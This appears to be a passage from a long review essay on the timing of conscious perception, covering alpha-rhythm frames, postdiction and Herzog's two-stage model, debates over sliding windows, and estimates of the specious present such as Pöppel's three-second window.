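Here the experimenters inferred a rhythm from behaviour, and Brookshire (2022) raised a statistical objection to many such inferences. Researchers often test for a rhythm by shuffling the time points and checking whether the real data fluctuate more strongly at some frequency than the shuffled data. But shuffling destroys all temporal structure, not only rhythm.

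Suppose a person's alertness drifts, so that accuracy at any moment is similar to accuracy 20 ms earlier. Accuracy will then rise and fall in irregular waves. The shuffled data will lack these waves, so the test may be positive for a rhythm even though nothing repeats regularly. Brookshire showed in simulations that this produces many false positives. When he reanalysed published data with methods that allow for drift, the evidence for rhythms disappeared.

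He mainly criticised work on attention, much of which concerns rhythms slower than alpha. A stricter test can also miss a weak but real rhythm, so his reanalysis doesn't prove that behaviour has no rhythms. His objection doesn't apply to the correlations between alpha and fusion thresholds, because those studies measure alpha directly with EEG.

### A link with alpha but no frames

If alpha frequency predicts how finely people can tell events apart, and changing that frequency changes their resolution, would that show that perception comes in frames?

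A correlation between the length of people's alpha cycles and the length of their integration windows would not settle Allport's question of whether the windows have borders, because a travelling moment could produce the same correlation. If one person pools signals over a sliding window of 83 ms and another over one of 125 ms, and each window is as long as that person's alpha cycle, the person with the shorter window will have the lower threshold, even though neither window has borders.

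There may not be a window in which the two flashes fuse. Samaha and Postle point out that people might report one flash because they missed the other. In their example, two 40 ms flashes with a 30 ms gap take up 110 ms, about one cycle at 9 Hz. The flashes then occur at nearly opposite points in the cycle, so the visual system may process one well and the other badly. Their flashes were identical, so the experiment couldn't distinguish a missed flash from a fused pair. They suggest using two striped patterns with different orientations. People would see a grid if the patterns fused, or stripes in one orientation if they missed a pattern.

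The possibility that people miss flashes is part of a broader alternative, the rhythmic account of alpha. On this account, the responsiveness of visual areas rises and falls over each cycle, which makes stimuli look stronger or weaker without dividing them into frames. This can also explain the double-flash illusion. The first beep resets the rhythm in visual areas, which become highly responsive again about one cycle later. A second beep at that point can make people see a flash that never happened. People with slower alpha reach this responsive phase later, so they see the illusion at longer gaps between beeps.

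The frame account implies that alpha affects the timing of visual responses, while the rhythmic account implies that it mainly affects their size. Morrow, Dou and Samaha (2023), in *Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses*, found no sign that faster alpha goes with earlier responses. Other recent work that Samaha and Romei cite found that the phase of alpha (the point it has reached in its cycle) mostly affects the size of the early visual response rather than its delay. Samaha and Romei accept that both findings could favour the rhythmic account.

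Alpha frequency also predicts performance on tasks that don't require people to separate events in time. In *Alpha frequency shapes perceptual sensitivity by modulating optimal phase likelihood*, Romei and Tarasi (2026) recorded 125 people as they looked for faint grey circles in a checkerboard shown for 59 ms, and analysed 116 of them. Accuracy was 76% in the third with the fastest alpha and 72% in the third with the slowest.

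Romei and Tarasi propose that a faster rhythm passes through more of its cycle while the stimulus is on the screen, so it is more likely to reach a phase that favours perception. In 59 ms, an 8 Hz rhythm covers 47% of a cycle and a 12 Hz rhythm covers 71%. They think of this as a kind of sampling, but the explanation would work without borders between frames, as long as some phases favour perception more than others. It might also apply to flash fusion, since a whole flash would be less likely to fall in a bad phase of a faster rhythm.

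Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, tested 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia on a task in which a second image makes the first harder to see. They included gaps longer than one alpha cycle, which should put the two images in separate frames, and concluded that alpha frequency affects more than temporal resolution. People with faster alpha also do better on other cognitive tasks, so alpha frequency may partly reflect how fast or how engaged a person's brain is in general.

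Phase is a better test of borders than frequency. If frames have borders, whether two flashes fuse should depend on when in the cycle they arrive. *Attention and working memory* describes an early experiment in which the same pair of flashes reportedly looked simultaneous at one phase of alpha and successive at the opposite phase. More recently, Ronconi and colleagues found that alpha phase predicted whether people saw one flash or two when the flashes were 40 ms apart. But the rhythmic account also predicts an effect of phase, because a flash is easier to miss at some phases than at others. To support frames, an experiment would have to show that people saw both flashes and that phase changed only whether the flashes looked simultaneous.

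Even frames of this kind might not all run at the alpha rate. In the same study by Ronconi and colleagues, a slower rhythm called theta (about 3 to 7 Hz) predicted whether people saw apparent motion between two flashes 120 ms apart. Studies of touch have looked for a link with the faster beta rhythm (about 15 to 35 Hz), with mixed results. Baumgarten, Schnitzler and Lange (2017), in *Beyond the Peak*, found that people's ability to separate two touches was unrelated to the peak frequencies of their brain rhythms. If the brain does use frames, it probably uses several sets at different speeds, and would still have to combine them into the single scene people experience.

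## Is conscious perception discrete or continuous?

Postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how people experience an earlier one, is the basis of another argument for discrete perception, one that doesn't depend on brain rhythms. If a stimulus hundreds of milliseconds after a flash can still change how the flash looks, perhaps people don't see the flash until the brain has finished collecting evidence about it. Michael Herzog's group in Lausanne thinks this is the case, and that the finished result becomes conscious all at once, so experience changes in steps.

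### When later events change earlier ones

In the colour phi illusion, a red disc appears briefly on one side of a screen and, after a short blank, a green disc appears on the other side. People see a single disc that moves across and turns abruptly from red to green about halfway, although the screen shows nothing between the two positions. The colour seems to change before the disc arrives, yet the brain has no information about the disc's destination or new colour until the green disc appears. In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) count this among the most striking evidence against continuous perception.

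The cutaneous rabbit is a similar illusion of touch. An experimenter taps someone in quick succession, first on the wrist and then near the elbow. The person feels taps hopping up the arm, including at places that nobody touched. The illusory taps seem to come before the real ones near the elbow, but they must depend on them.

Suppose the red disc appears at 0 ms and the green one at 200 ms. Experience might lag until the brain has processed both discs, so the person only ever experiences a moving disc. Or the person might first see what the screen shows, a red disc, a blank and a green disc, and then have that memory immediately replaced by a false memory of movement. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne called the delay explanation "Stalinesque", after show trials with invented evidence, and the memory explanation "Orwellian", after the rewritten history in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

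Dennett and Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that no experiment could tell these two explanations apart. Under both, the person sincerely reports a moving disc, because they have only the edited version by the time they answer. Brain recordings can't decide between them either, since both explanations can include the same processing steps and differ only in whether the early steps were conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that there is no fact about which explanation is right.

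Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, describes a further option from the philosopher Rick Grush. On Grush's account, each experience covers a short period of time, and the periods covered by successive experiences can overlap. The person first experiences the recent past as containing a blank screen, and a moment later experiences that same period as containing a moving disc. Here the brain revises the experience, whereas in the Orwellian case it revises a memory.

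Arstila thinks that Dennett and Kinsbourne were too pessimistic about at least one postdictive effect, metacontrast masking, in which a shape that appears just after another and borders it can make the earlier one invisible. He cites later research as evidence on whether people see the earlier shape at first. For example, Lachter and Durgin reported in 1999 that people detected the masked shape much better when they answered quickly than when they answered slowly, as if they briefly had the information and then lost it. But a defender of delay can say that the quick answers relied on unconscious information, which brings back the original problem.

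Postdiction is therefore hard to explain on the simplest continuous view, which says that people experience each event as soon as the brain has processed it and never revise the experience. Arstila thinks that differences in processing time can explain postdiction even on that view. Postdiction doesn't show that perception is discrete, because experience could be delayed or revised and still change smoothly.

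### Two streams of lines

Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, tested whether postdiction has borders in time, using a display called sequential metacontrast. A vertical line appears at the centre of a screen for 20 ms. Pairs of lines follow, one line on each side and each pair further out than the last, so people see two streams of lines moving away from the centre. After the first pair, a new one starts every 40 ms. With 18 pairs, the display lasts 750 ms. The later lines mask the central line, so people don't see it.

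Each line has an upper and a lower half. The halves usually line up, but the experimenters can shift the lower half slightly to the left or right, a shift called an offset. If only the central line has an offset, people see an offset in the moving stream, even though every line in the stream is straight. If a line in the stream also has an offset, the two add up when they are in the same direction and cancel out when they are in opposite directions.

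The experimenters first adjusted the size of the offsets so that each observer got the direction of a single offset right about 75% of the time. Observers then attended to one stream and pressed a button to say whether the offset was to the left or right. The score was how often their answers matched the central line's offset. With two opposite offsets, it should be about 75% if only the central one affects the answer, 25% if only the later one does, and 50% if they cancel.

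In the first experiment, ten people scored around 50% when the opposite offset came 290 or 450 ms after the central line. When it came after 570 ms, they scored around 25%, so they were reporting the later offset.

A score of 50% could also mean that people saw both offsets and picked one at random. The experimenters therefore explained the display to the same people and asked them to report only the central offset. Nobody could do it at 290 ms, but about half of them could at 450 ms. The researchers call this mandatory integration because people can't separate the offsets even when they know about them and try. Another 12 people, tested with gaps between 50 and 290 ms, couldn't separate them either. Visible persistence usually lasts less than 100 ms in such displays, so it can't explain the result.

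A window that slides forward smoothly and covers roughly the last 450 ms would explain the results so far as well as separate windows would. The second experiment added a third offset to distinguish between the two. The central line, at 0 ms, was offset one way, a line at 330 ms was offset the opposite way, and a line at 490 ms was offset the same way as the central one. The offsets at 330 and 490 ms are only 160 ms apart, and they are closer together on the screen than the offsets at 0 and 330 ms.

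| Pair of offsets | Gap | Prediction of a sliding 450 ms window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 330 ms | 330 ms | Fuse | Fused |
| 330 and 490 ms | 160 ms | Fuse | Stayed separate |
| 0 and 490 ms | 490 ms | Stay separate | Stayed separate |

When people tried to report the central offset, they scored close to 50%, because the offset at 330 ms cancelled it. But they could report the offset at 490 ms. The time between offsets can't explain this pattern on its own, because if offsets 330 ms apart fuse, offsets 160 ms apart should too. An integration window that ended somewhere between 330 and 490 ms would explain it.

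A third experiment kept the central line straight and gave the lines at 330 and 490 ms opposite offsets. People could report both, which suggests that the window opens when the display starts, not when the first offset appears. In a fourth experiment, with an 830 ms display, three offsets after 450 ms fused with one another but not with earlier ones, as if a second window had opened. The stimulus starts these windows, unlike alpha frames, which run continuously in the background.

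The effect is large, but each experiment's main result comes from only eight to ten people. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded two of 11 observers because they had failed to fuse the offsets at 0 and 330 ms when these appeared alone. This was reasonable, since the three-offset test makes sense only for someone who fuses that pair, but it means the result describes only people whose border falls in the expected place.

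The windows also seem to belong to particular objects. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues report that an offset in one stream doesn't carry over into the other, and that removing lines so that the motion looks interrupted can stop integration altogether. *Investigating the relationship between subjective perception and unconscious feature integration* (Vogelsang, Menétrey and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that people who group the lines differently also integrate the offsets differently, and tests this link using lines of similar or different colours. If integration depends on what a person sees as one object, a boundary between windows in one stream needn't be a boundary in everything the person experiences.

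### The two-stage model

In *All in Good Time*, Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) argue that long-lasting postdictive effects favour a two-stage model. In the first stage, which can last for hundreds of milliseconds, the brain analyses signals unconsciously, almost continuously and with fine temporal resolution. In the second, the result becomes conscious as a single percept at a particular moment.

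Suppose a green line appears on a screen for 50 ms. In the version of the model that Herzog and colleagues published in 2016, some parts of the brain register its colour, others its slant and others its duration. The brain represents the duration as a label equivalent to "50 ms", just as it represents the colour as a label equivalent to "green". When the analysis is complete, the person becomes conscious of all these features together. The person doesn't see the line while it is on the screen, and the percept needn't last 50 ms.

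Events in one of Herzog's windows can carry labels that give their order, whereas events in one of Stroud's perceptual moments look simultaneous. Herzog's model can therefore combine slow updates with fine temporal resolution. Herzog and colleagues note that people can perceive apparent motion from a difference of only 3 ms between two stimuli, which a camera taking a picture every 40 ms would usually miss. In their view, the threshold for telling two discs apart in time measures the resolution of the unconscious stage.

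The updates don't have to come at regular intervals either. Herzog and colleagues speculate that a percept occurs when brain activity settles into a stable pattern, or attractor state, and that settling takes longer for harder problems.

Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues turned the idea into a computer model. Each line has its own memory store, and while the line is on the screen, the evidence *E* in its store changes according to

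d*E*/d*t* = *s* − *E*/*τ*

where *s* is +1 for an offset in the same direction as the central one, −1 for an offset in the opposite direction and 0 for a straight line. The constant *τ* determines how quickly the evidence leaks away. When the line disappears, the store keeps its value. At the end of the window, which the researchers set at 425 ms, the model adds up the stores for the attended stream and passes the total to a second network, which decides between left and right.

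With offsets at 0, 330 and 490 ms, the first total contains a positive and a negative value of similar size, which cancel, so the network responds at random. The offset at 490 ms falls in the next window, where nothing cancels it. A standard model of decision-making would fail because it would reach a decision about the first offset before the second appeared. The researchers chose the model's settings by hand to match the first experiment, then used the same settings for the others. In one condition, they gave people with longer windows a value of 475 ms. They call the model a proof of principle, which is fair because it shows that separate windows can produce the results, not that the brain uses them.

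A different kind of experiment also suggests a long unconscious stage. If a line with an offset appears for 30 ms and a line with the opposite offset replaces it for 30 ms more, people see one line with a blend of the two offsets. *Invisibility and interpretation* reports that people asked which of the two lines was offset to the right were correct about 52% of the time, close to guessing. Yet a magnetic pulse delivered to the back of the head long after both lines have gone can make one offset or the other dominate the blend. Published descriptions put the latest effective pulse between 360 and 420 ms.

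Herzog and colleagues infer that the person can't have become conscious of the blend before about 400 ms. Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument bears on this inference, because a late pulse might instead alter an experience that has already begun, or the memory of it. The inference also concerns only one feature, the direction of the line's offset, and the person might see the line well before that direction is settled.

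Michel and Doerig, in *A new empirical challenge for local theories of consciousness*, use long-lasting postdiction to argue against theories on which people are conscious of a feature if the brain's sensory areas represent and process it adequately. In 2025 Fleming and Michel went further and argued that conscious vision generally takes at least 350 ms and is therefore too slow to guide rapid action. De Jong, in *Conscious vision*, replies that their reading of postdiction makes their model too discrete and serial.

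Hogendoorn (2021) proposes an alternative in which the brain represents a timeline rather than a single moment. This requires neither a long wait nor separate percepts. The brain predicts ahead to compensate for its own delays and revises earlier parts of the timeline as more information arrives. A disc could then be visible early, with its movement added later. The proposal easily accommodates colour phi, but it would need a further rule to explain why an offset at 490 ms does not affect the one at 330 ms.

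### Would a sliding window work just as well?

*In the interest of saving time* (Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues, 2018) accepts that postdiction occurs but denies that it supports discrete perception. Light and sound from the same event reach the senses at different times, so the brain has to reconcile signals over some period anyway. A sliding window could do this while updating continuously. The paper cites a model of motion illusions in which the brain's estimate of what happened at any moment also draws on signals from roughly the next 100 ms.

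Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) reply in *Building perception block by block* that a sliding window would produce too many percepts. For example, suppose the window covers the last 300 ms, and two very brief discs appear at 0 and 200 ms. Between 0 and 200 ms the window contains only the first disc, so the person should see a stationary disc. Between 200 and 300 ms it contains both, so the person should see movement. From 300 to 500 ms it contains only the second, so the person should see another stationary disc. But people report a single moving disc.

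This is a good objection to a window that turns whatever it contains directly into experience. It is weaker against the model that Fekete and colleagues cite, in which experience lags behind the stimulus. If the lag is longer than the gap between the discs, the brain already has information about the second disc when it determines what happened at the time of the first, so the person needn't see a stationary disc at the start. The three-offset experiment is a greater problem for this continuous account, because a lag doesn't create borders. The account would also need something that restarts integration, perhaps related to how vision tracks a moving object.

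Fekete and colleagues also argue that a single conscious state can't contain a whole movement. If the brain state stays the same while the disc seems to move, either the person doesn't really experience the disc in different places at different times, or their experience changes while their brain doesn't, which would mean that consciousness doesn't depend entirely on physical processes. They conclude that a discrete account needs a new brain state for each position the disc seems to pass through. With ten positions in one 350 ms cycle of colour phi, the brain would have to switch states about 29 times a second.

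To see whether visual cortex could switch that fast, Fekete and colleagues used recordings of an awake monkey's primary visual cortex responding to patterns shown for 50 ms. From these they calculated how it would respond to a signal that jumped abruptly between two values. The predicted activity jumped with the signal at 2 Hz but changed smoothly at 20 Hz. The calculation covers only one brain area and assumes that responses to successive stimuli add up, though the team cites recordings from cats which suggest that real responses might be even slower.

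Doerig and colleagues reply that the brain doesn't need a moving signal to represent movement. A nerve cell that detects leftward motion can represent it just by being active. One brain state could represent the disc's entire path, and a different path would involve a different state, so consciousness would still depend on the brain. If they are right, the model needs only two or three updates a second, and Fekete and colleagues' own calculation allows abrupt switches at about that rate.

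In giving this reply, Doerig and colleagues accept that the experience of motion only seems to extend through time. They describe their position as close to illusionism, which denies that experiences really have the special qualities they seem to have. Someone who thinks that experience itself unfolds as the disc moves will reject this. The disagreement is about how an experience relates to what it presents, and faster recordings of visual cortex wouldn't resolve it.

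Fekete and colleagues are more persuasive about ordinary experience. Most of the experiments use one or two isolated stimuli, whereas someone crossing a street sees many objects at once and also hears and feels things. If 20 objects each updated twice a second at unrelated times, something in the person's experience would change every 25 ms on average, which would be hard to distinguish from continuous change. EEG activity is typically less synchronised in alert people than in people under anaesthesia, the opposite of what we would expect if everything updated together.

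### The trouble with frames

White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, reviews a much wider range of proposals. He concludes that nobody has falsified the idea of frames, but the evidence doesn't consistently support any particular frame length. He often finds that a specific visual process can explain results that seemed to require a general frame.

Ansbacher reported in 1944 that an arc on a spinning wheel looks shorter than it is, and looks shorter still as the wheel speeds up. He explained this by supposing that vision takes about 12 samples a second, or one every 80 ms. Most later studies found a smaller effect than he did, and some researchers attribute the effect to masking between successive positions of the arc.

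White also discusses an argument based on Albert Michotte's experiments, in which a moving object touched a stationary one and the second object then moved off. If it moved within 56 ms, people saw the first object push it. With delays of 56 to 140 ms, they still had some impression of a push, but the objects seemed to stick together briefly. With longer delays, they almost never saw a push. Tim Shallice inferred in 1964 that a perceptual moment lasts about 100 ms, and that objects seem to stick when their contact fills a whole moment. But if everything within a moment looks simultaneous, as Stroud held, contact that fills a single moment should seem to have no duration.

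Discrete frames should also make experience jerky. White compares this jerkiness with akinetopsia, a rare loss of motion perception. One patient with the condition saw a series of still images and couldn't judge when to stop pouring tea into a cup. Static frames should produce a faster version of this, unless their contents blur together or the brain fills in the continuity. White adds that the brain would need to store information waiting to enter the next frame and assign signals from different senses to the same frame.

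Not all of this applies to the two-stage model. Its windows don't make their contents look simultaneous, and a percept that includes a label for motion needn't look like a still image. White's point that perception adapts its timing to competing demands also counts mainly against regular frames, which Herzog's group rejects. But the model still needs a store, and it doesn't explain how the brain would coordinate windows across many objects and senses. White's later account in *The perceived present* includes markers for order and duration, one of which could represent that a stimulus lasted 50 ms. Labels of this kind are therefore compatible with rejecting frames, so evidence for them isn't evidence for discrete perception.

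### Steps without gaps

The content of perception could change in steps without consciousness stopping between them. Herzog and colleagues compare perception to a digital watch, which counts the vibrations of a crystal continuously but changes its display once a minute. The display doesn't go blank between changes. White, in a letter to Inference (2022), likewise describes a frame as beginning as a whole, staying unchanged and then giving way to the next.

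Alternatively, each percept might last only an instant, with no experience until the next one. Herzog and colleagues draw their model this way in one diagram, but they say in the caption that a percept might equally stay constant until the next one replaces it, and that experiments can't determine which is right.

Suppose windows last 450 ms. If each percept lasts until the next, the person is conscious the whole time. If each lasts 20 ms, the person is conscious for less than 5% of the time, which would matter a great deal to anyone measuring how much experience a person has. But the percepts would contain the same labels in both cases, so the person would report the same offsets, movements and durations. They wouldn't notice the gaps either, because they would have no experience during a gap and no label to record it afterwards. The experiments with streams of lines measure which offsets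 fuse, not whether the person is experiencing anything during the fusion, so they aren't evidence of gaps.

Researchers also disagree about how often the steps occur. Rufin VanRullen, whose work on alpha supports about ten updates a second, argued in a review for Inference that two a second is probably too slow. Viewers lose little information from a film until its frame rate drops well below about ten a second. He suggests a hierarchy of at least three stages leading up to conscious perception. A defender of the two-stage model could reply that the film test measures the resolution of the unconscious stage, since one percept can include labels for several changes. That reply is consistent, but if it is right, the rate of conscious updates is very hard to measure.

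### What sets the length of the window?

Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023), in *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, used the same two streams of lines to test whether the brain stops integrating once it has enough evidence about a stimulus. They found that the extent of integration depends on processing load, meaning how much work the stimulus requires, not on how much evidence has accumulated. They also found that it depends on elapsed time, not on the number of lines.

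To illustrate the second finding, suppose a window lasts 450 ms when lines appear every 40 ms. If the brain closed the window after a fixed number of lines, showing a line every 80 ms would roughly double the window's length. If elapsed time determines when the window closes, it would still last about 450 ms but contain about half as many lines.

*Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli*, a more recent study that decoded offsets from brain activity, also supports long unconscious windows, but found that the timing of the unconscious and conscious stages can vary even within the same kind of display. It suggests that windows in the line experiments may be long because the brain has to process motion, and that conscious perception may emerge earlier in other tasks.

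If the window's length depends on load, 450 ms can't be a fixed duration that every conscious percept requires. In the 2019 experiments, some people could separate offsets 450 ms apart and others couldn't, and Vogelsang and colleagues found that the length also changes with load. Consciousness could still have an absolute timescale if the window had a minimum length, but none of these experiments shows that a shorter window would fail to produce experience.

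The finding that the window depends on elapsed time rather than the number of events doesn't favour the absolute view over the relative one. Showing the lines faster or slower changes only the stimulus, not the speed of the brain's own processes.

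## How long is the experienced present?

Whether perception changes in steps or smoothly, each experience seems to cover more than an instant. Someone who looks at a clock can see the second hand move, but they know that the hour hand has moved only because they remember where it was. Seeing the second hand move seems to require being aware of several of its positions together. This is the usual reason to believe in a specious present. Estimates of its length range from about 0.3 to 12 seconds.

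### Clay, James and a dozen seconds

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), took the term "specious present" from an author he called E. R. Clay. Andersen explains in *The Development of the 'Specious Present' and James' Views on Temporal Experience* that this was really E. Robert Kelly, a retired Boston cigar manufacturer who published his only book on the subject anonymously in 1882. Kelly observed that when a bar of a song ends, all its notes seem to the listener to belong to the present. Someone who has just watched a meteor has the same impression of all its positions. Kelly called this present specious because it really consists of the recent past.

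The English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson independently had much the same idea. Both men drew on a Scottish tradition that included Thomas Reid, who held the opposite view. He thought people perceive only a single instant of any movement and remember the rest, though they seem to perceive all of it.

James sided with Kelly, describing the present as "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back", from which we look both ways into time. If one thought contains items A to G, the next contains B to H, so the oldest item drops out as a new one arrives. This resembles Allport's travelling moment, but James's window is far longer.

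Later authors disagree about how long James thought the specious present was. White puts his figure at about 6 seconds, Dainton at about 12, and Andersen at 12 or more. Both 6 and 12 seconds appear in James's chapter, and both come from experiments in the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory. Wundt found that people could grasp twelve sounds as a single group if the sounds came 0.3 to 0.5 seconds apart, a total of 3.6 to 6 seconds. His pupil Dietze found that people could grasp up to forty sounds if they heard them as five groups of eight or eight groups of five. James multiplied forty by 0.3 seconds to get 12. He concluded that the core of the specious present is "probably the dozen seconds or less that have just elapsed", with a vague fringe on either side.

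James's upper limit of twelve seconds is generous. Dietze's listeners did best with gaps of 0.18 to 0.3 seconds between sounds, and at the shorter gap forty sounds take only about 7 seconds. When listeners grouped the sounds only in pairs, they managed sixteen, which take less than 5 seconds even at the longer gap.

Dietze's listeners also had to recognise a series when they heard it again, without confusing it with a longer or shorter one. They could have done this by noticing that there were five groups of eight, even if they no longer heard the first group when the last one came. James himself insisted that recalling an event is different from perceiving it as just past. Dietze's test doesn't show which of these his listeners were doing.

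### What the estimates measure

The more recent estimates are shorter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives figures from the philosophers Galen Strawson, Michael Lockwood and Dainton himself, and from the psychologists Vittorio Benussi, Paul Fraisse and Ernst Pöppel (who also proposed the 30 ms unit).

| Who | Length of the present | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson | about 0.3 s | Philosopher's estimate |
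| Dainton | 0.5 s or less | Philosopher's tentative estimate |
| Benussi | 0.75 s | Experiments with brief displays, on the longest change people can take in as a whole |
| Lockwood | 1–1.5 s | Philosopher's estimate, in reply to Dainton's |
| Pöppel | 2–3 s | Changes in how people reproduce durations, group beats and see ambiguous figures |
| Fraisse | up to 5 s | Review of research on how people perceive durations without relying on memory |
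| Wundt | 3.6–6 s | Longest series of beats that people grasp as a group |
| James | 12 s or less | The same, with beats in several smaller groups |

Strawson, Dainton, Lockwood and Benussi all take the experienced present to be the longest stretch within which a person experiences change as a whole. Wundt and Dietze measured how long a series people can recognise. Fraisse was interested in how long a duration people can perceive without having to remember when it began. Pöppel looked for a duration at which people's performance changes on a range of tasks. These could all be real limits of different lengths.

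The length of the specious present is easily confused with the interval that people judge most accurately, as the figure of 0.75 seconds shows. James lists seven measurements of that interval, and five of them lie between 0.71 and 0.75 seconds. In 1951 the philosopher J. D. Mabbott complained that his colleagues took 0.75 seconds to be the measured length of the specious present. He traced the figure largely to these experiments by Wundt's followers, which tested accuracy, and added that later researchers had failed to replicate them. Benussi's figure is also 0.75 seconds, but he was trying to measure the specious present itself.

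Dainton suggests getting a rough estimate by asking ordinary people how the span they experience as a whole compares with three seconds of white noise. Most of us know what that is like. If most people say "about half", a typical specious present lasts around 1.5 seconds. These answers would be only a starting point, since the length may differ between people and between hearing and sight.

### The case for three seconds

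Pöppel's proposal is the most ambitious, because it makes the present a general unit of mental life. He thinks the brain automatically groups events into windows of about three seconds, before it works out what they mean. The same window should therefore appear in seeing, hearing, speaking and moving. *In the jungle of time* suggests that the window might help the brain notice change. To do this, the brain has to compare its present state with an earlier one before the earlier one fades, so it keeps each percept or thought the same for up to three seconds and then lets in a new one.

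Marc Wittmann's concept of the experienced moment allows more variation. He and Carlos Montemayor put its lower limit at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and its upper limit at about three seconds. Pöppel also says three seconds is an operating range, not a physical constant.

White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, reviews the evidence that Pöppel and Wittmann cite. He accepts that a biological window would vary somewhat, but argues that if there is one general window, its average length should be similar across tasks, and the process should be automatic and combine information over time. He concludes that hardly any of the evidence meets these conditions.

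In duration reproduction experiments, people see or hear something for a few seconds and then hold down a button for what they think is the same time. Pöppel cites studies in which people were accurate up to three seconds but fell increasingly short on longer durations. The researchers fitted one straight line to the results below three seconds and another to those above. White saw in the same results errors that grow steadily, with no clear bend at three seconds.

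He finds better evidence in a 1930 experiment by Herbert Woodrow, who tested durations from 0.2 to 30 seconds and told people not to count, move rhythmically or attend to their breathing. Up to 2 seconds, their answers varied by about 8 to 10% of the average. Beyond that, the variation jumped to 16 or 17%, and people said they were now guessing.

Ulbrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people time short durations automatically by giving them a second task to do at the same time. If they do, the second task should interfere only with timing longer durations. People with better working memory, who should cope better with two tasks, were more accurate than others for sounds of 4 and 5 seconds and for lights of 3 and 5 seconds. Working memory made no significant difference for shorter stimuli. This fits a change in how people time durations at about three seconds, though the pattern is less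 consistent because there was no difference for lights of 4 seconds.

Three other studies also gave people a second task and found no such change. Fortin and Couture tested durations from 1.85 to 6.45 seconds and found that making the second task harder had much the same effect at each duration. Macar, Grondin and Casini found similar effects at 1.5 and 3 seconds, and Brown at 2 and 5 seconds. These results are hard to reconcile with Pöppel's view that timing is automatic at 1.5 or 2 seconds, since a second task shouldn't disrupt an automatic process. If timing has a critical duration at all, White thinks it lies between 1 and 1.5 seconds, where many studies find that errors begin to grow faster than the duration.

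In *The temporal transition zone*, a reproduction study published after White's review, Zhao, Mu and colleagues (2024) varied the pause between a stimulus and the person's attempt to reproduce its duration. Reproductions grew longer as the pause increased to about three seconds, then levelled off beyond four seconds. The team takes this as evidence of a three-second window. The result may well show how a remembered duration changes in the first few seconds, but it doesn't show that people still experience the stimulus as present during the pause.

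White has a similar worry about all these experiments. In the best-known model of timing, a pacemaker sends out regular pulses and a counter adds them up. This counter could become unreliable after two seconds even if no single experience spanned those two seconds.

People who tap in time with a metronome usually tap slightly before each beat. Mates and colleagues, including Pöppel, found that once the beats were more than 1.8 seconds apart, timing became more erratic and some taps came so late that people must have been reacting to the beat.

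Repp and Doggett saw a similar change at 2.5 seconds, but it disappeared when they told people to predict every beat. People had apparently chosen to wait for the beat because predicting it had become hard work. In another experiment, a second task disrupted tapping at intervals of 1.5 seconds or more, which would make the automatic window half as long as Pöppel's.

**Grouping clicks.** People who listen to identical clicks tend to hear them in groups, with a stress on every second or third click. Szelag and colleagues asked people how many clicks they could fit into one group at different speeds. At one click a second, a group lasted about 2.9 seconds on average, close to Pöppel's value, but at five clicks a second it lasted about one second.

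People grouped about three beats at the slow speed and five at the fast one, whereas a fixed three-second window should hold three and fifteen. Group length also varied widely between individuals, from 1.3 to 4.4 seconds at the slow speed.

White adds that people mostly stop hearing groups when the beats are more than about 1.5 seconds apart, which he considers too short for a three-second window. But Szelag and colleagues calculated the length of a group by multiplying the number of beats by the gap between them, and by that method two beats 1.5 seconds apart fill exactly three seconds. Pöppel would find it much harder to explain why groups shrink at faster speeds.

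**Ambiguous figures.** The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Pöppel and Wittmann say it flips about every three seconds because each view lasts for one window. In the experiments White collected, the average time between flips ranged from 4.4 to 7.5 seconds. *Novel method to measure temporal windows based on eye movements* cites averages of 2.0 to 3.2 seconds, so the figure depends partly on which studies one chooses. The paper also notes doubts about whether the flips reflect a rhythm in perception at all.

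The cause of the flips matters more than their average rate. When Orbach and colleagues made the cube blink on and off, the average time between flips ranged from 1.6 to 12.5 seconds, depending on how long the cube was off. People can also hold on to one view by attending to it. Wernery and colleagues compared the cube with a repeating pair of German syllables that sounds like either "augen" (eyes) or "genau" (exactly). If one window controlled both, people whose cube flipped quickly should also have heard the words switch quickly, but they didn't tend to. White thinks the nerve cells supporting one view tire until those supporting the other take over, which needn't have anything to do with the length of the present.

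Schleidt and colleagues filmed people in several cultures as they chopped, peeled, poured and wiped, and found that actions most often lasted 2 to 3 seconds. But the researchers decided where each action began and ended, and they knew what result they hoped to find.

Such decisions can greatly change the result. One study of people eating counted any pause of at least 1.5 seconds as the end of a burst of chewing, and the average burst lasted 2.9 seconds. Another required a pause of 2 seconds and found an average of 13 seconds. White also reviewed studies in which people divided films of behaviour into the smallest units that seemed natural to them, and the average unit length ranged from 3.5 to 19.1 seconds.

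A study of reading provides stronger evidence. Roll and colleagues (2012) showed readers three clauses over 2.7, 4.0 or 8.1 seconds and recorded their brain activity. At every speed, the recordings suggested that readers marked the end of a phrase about every 2.7 seconds. White accepts that this timing depends on seconds, not the number of clauses, but he attributes it to how quickly people forget exact wording. They can lose about half of it within three seconds if they can't rehearse it. If he is right, the 2.7-second interval reflects a limit on memory for wording, which isn't obviously a limit on what people experience as present.

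**Attention and surprise.** After something flashes in one place, people are slower to notice anything else there. This slowing can last three seconds, but it lasted six when researchers flashed stimuli in several places, and it may occur only when people are searching for something. Pöppel also cites a brain response to an unexpected sound in a regular series. In one study, this response was strongest when the sounds came three seconds apart, but it still occurred with gaps of nine seconds, and the study's title says that the memory involved lasts about ten.

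### What is left of the three-second window?

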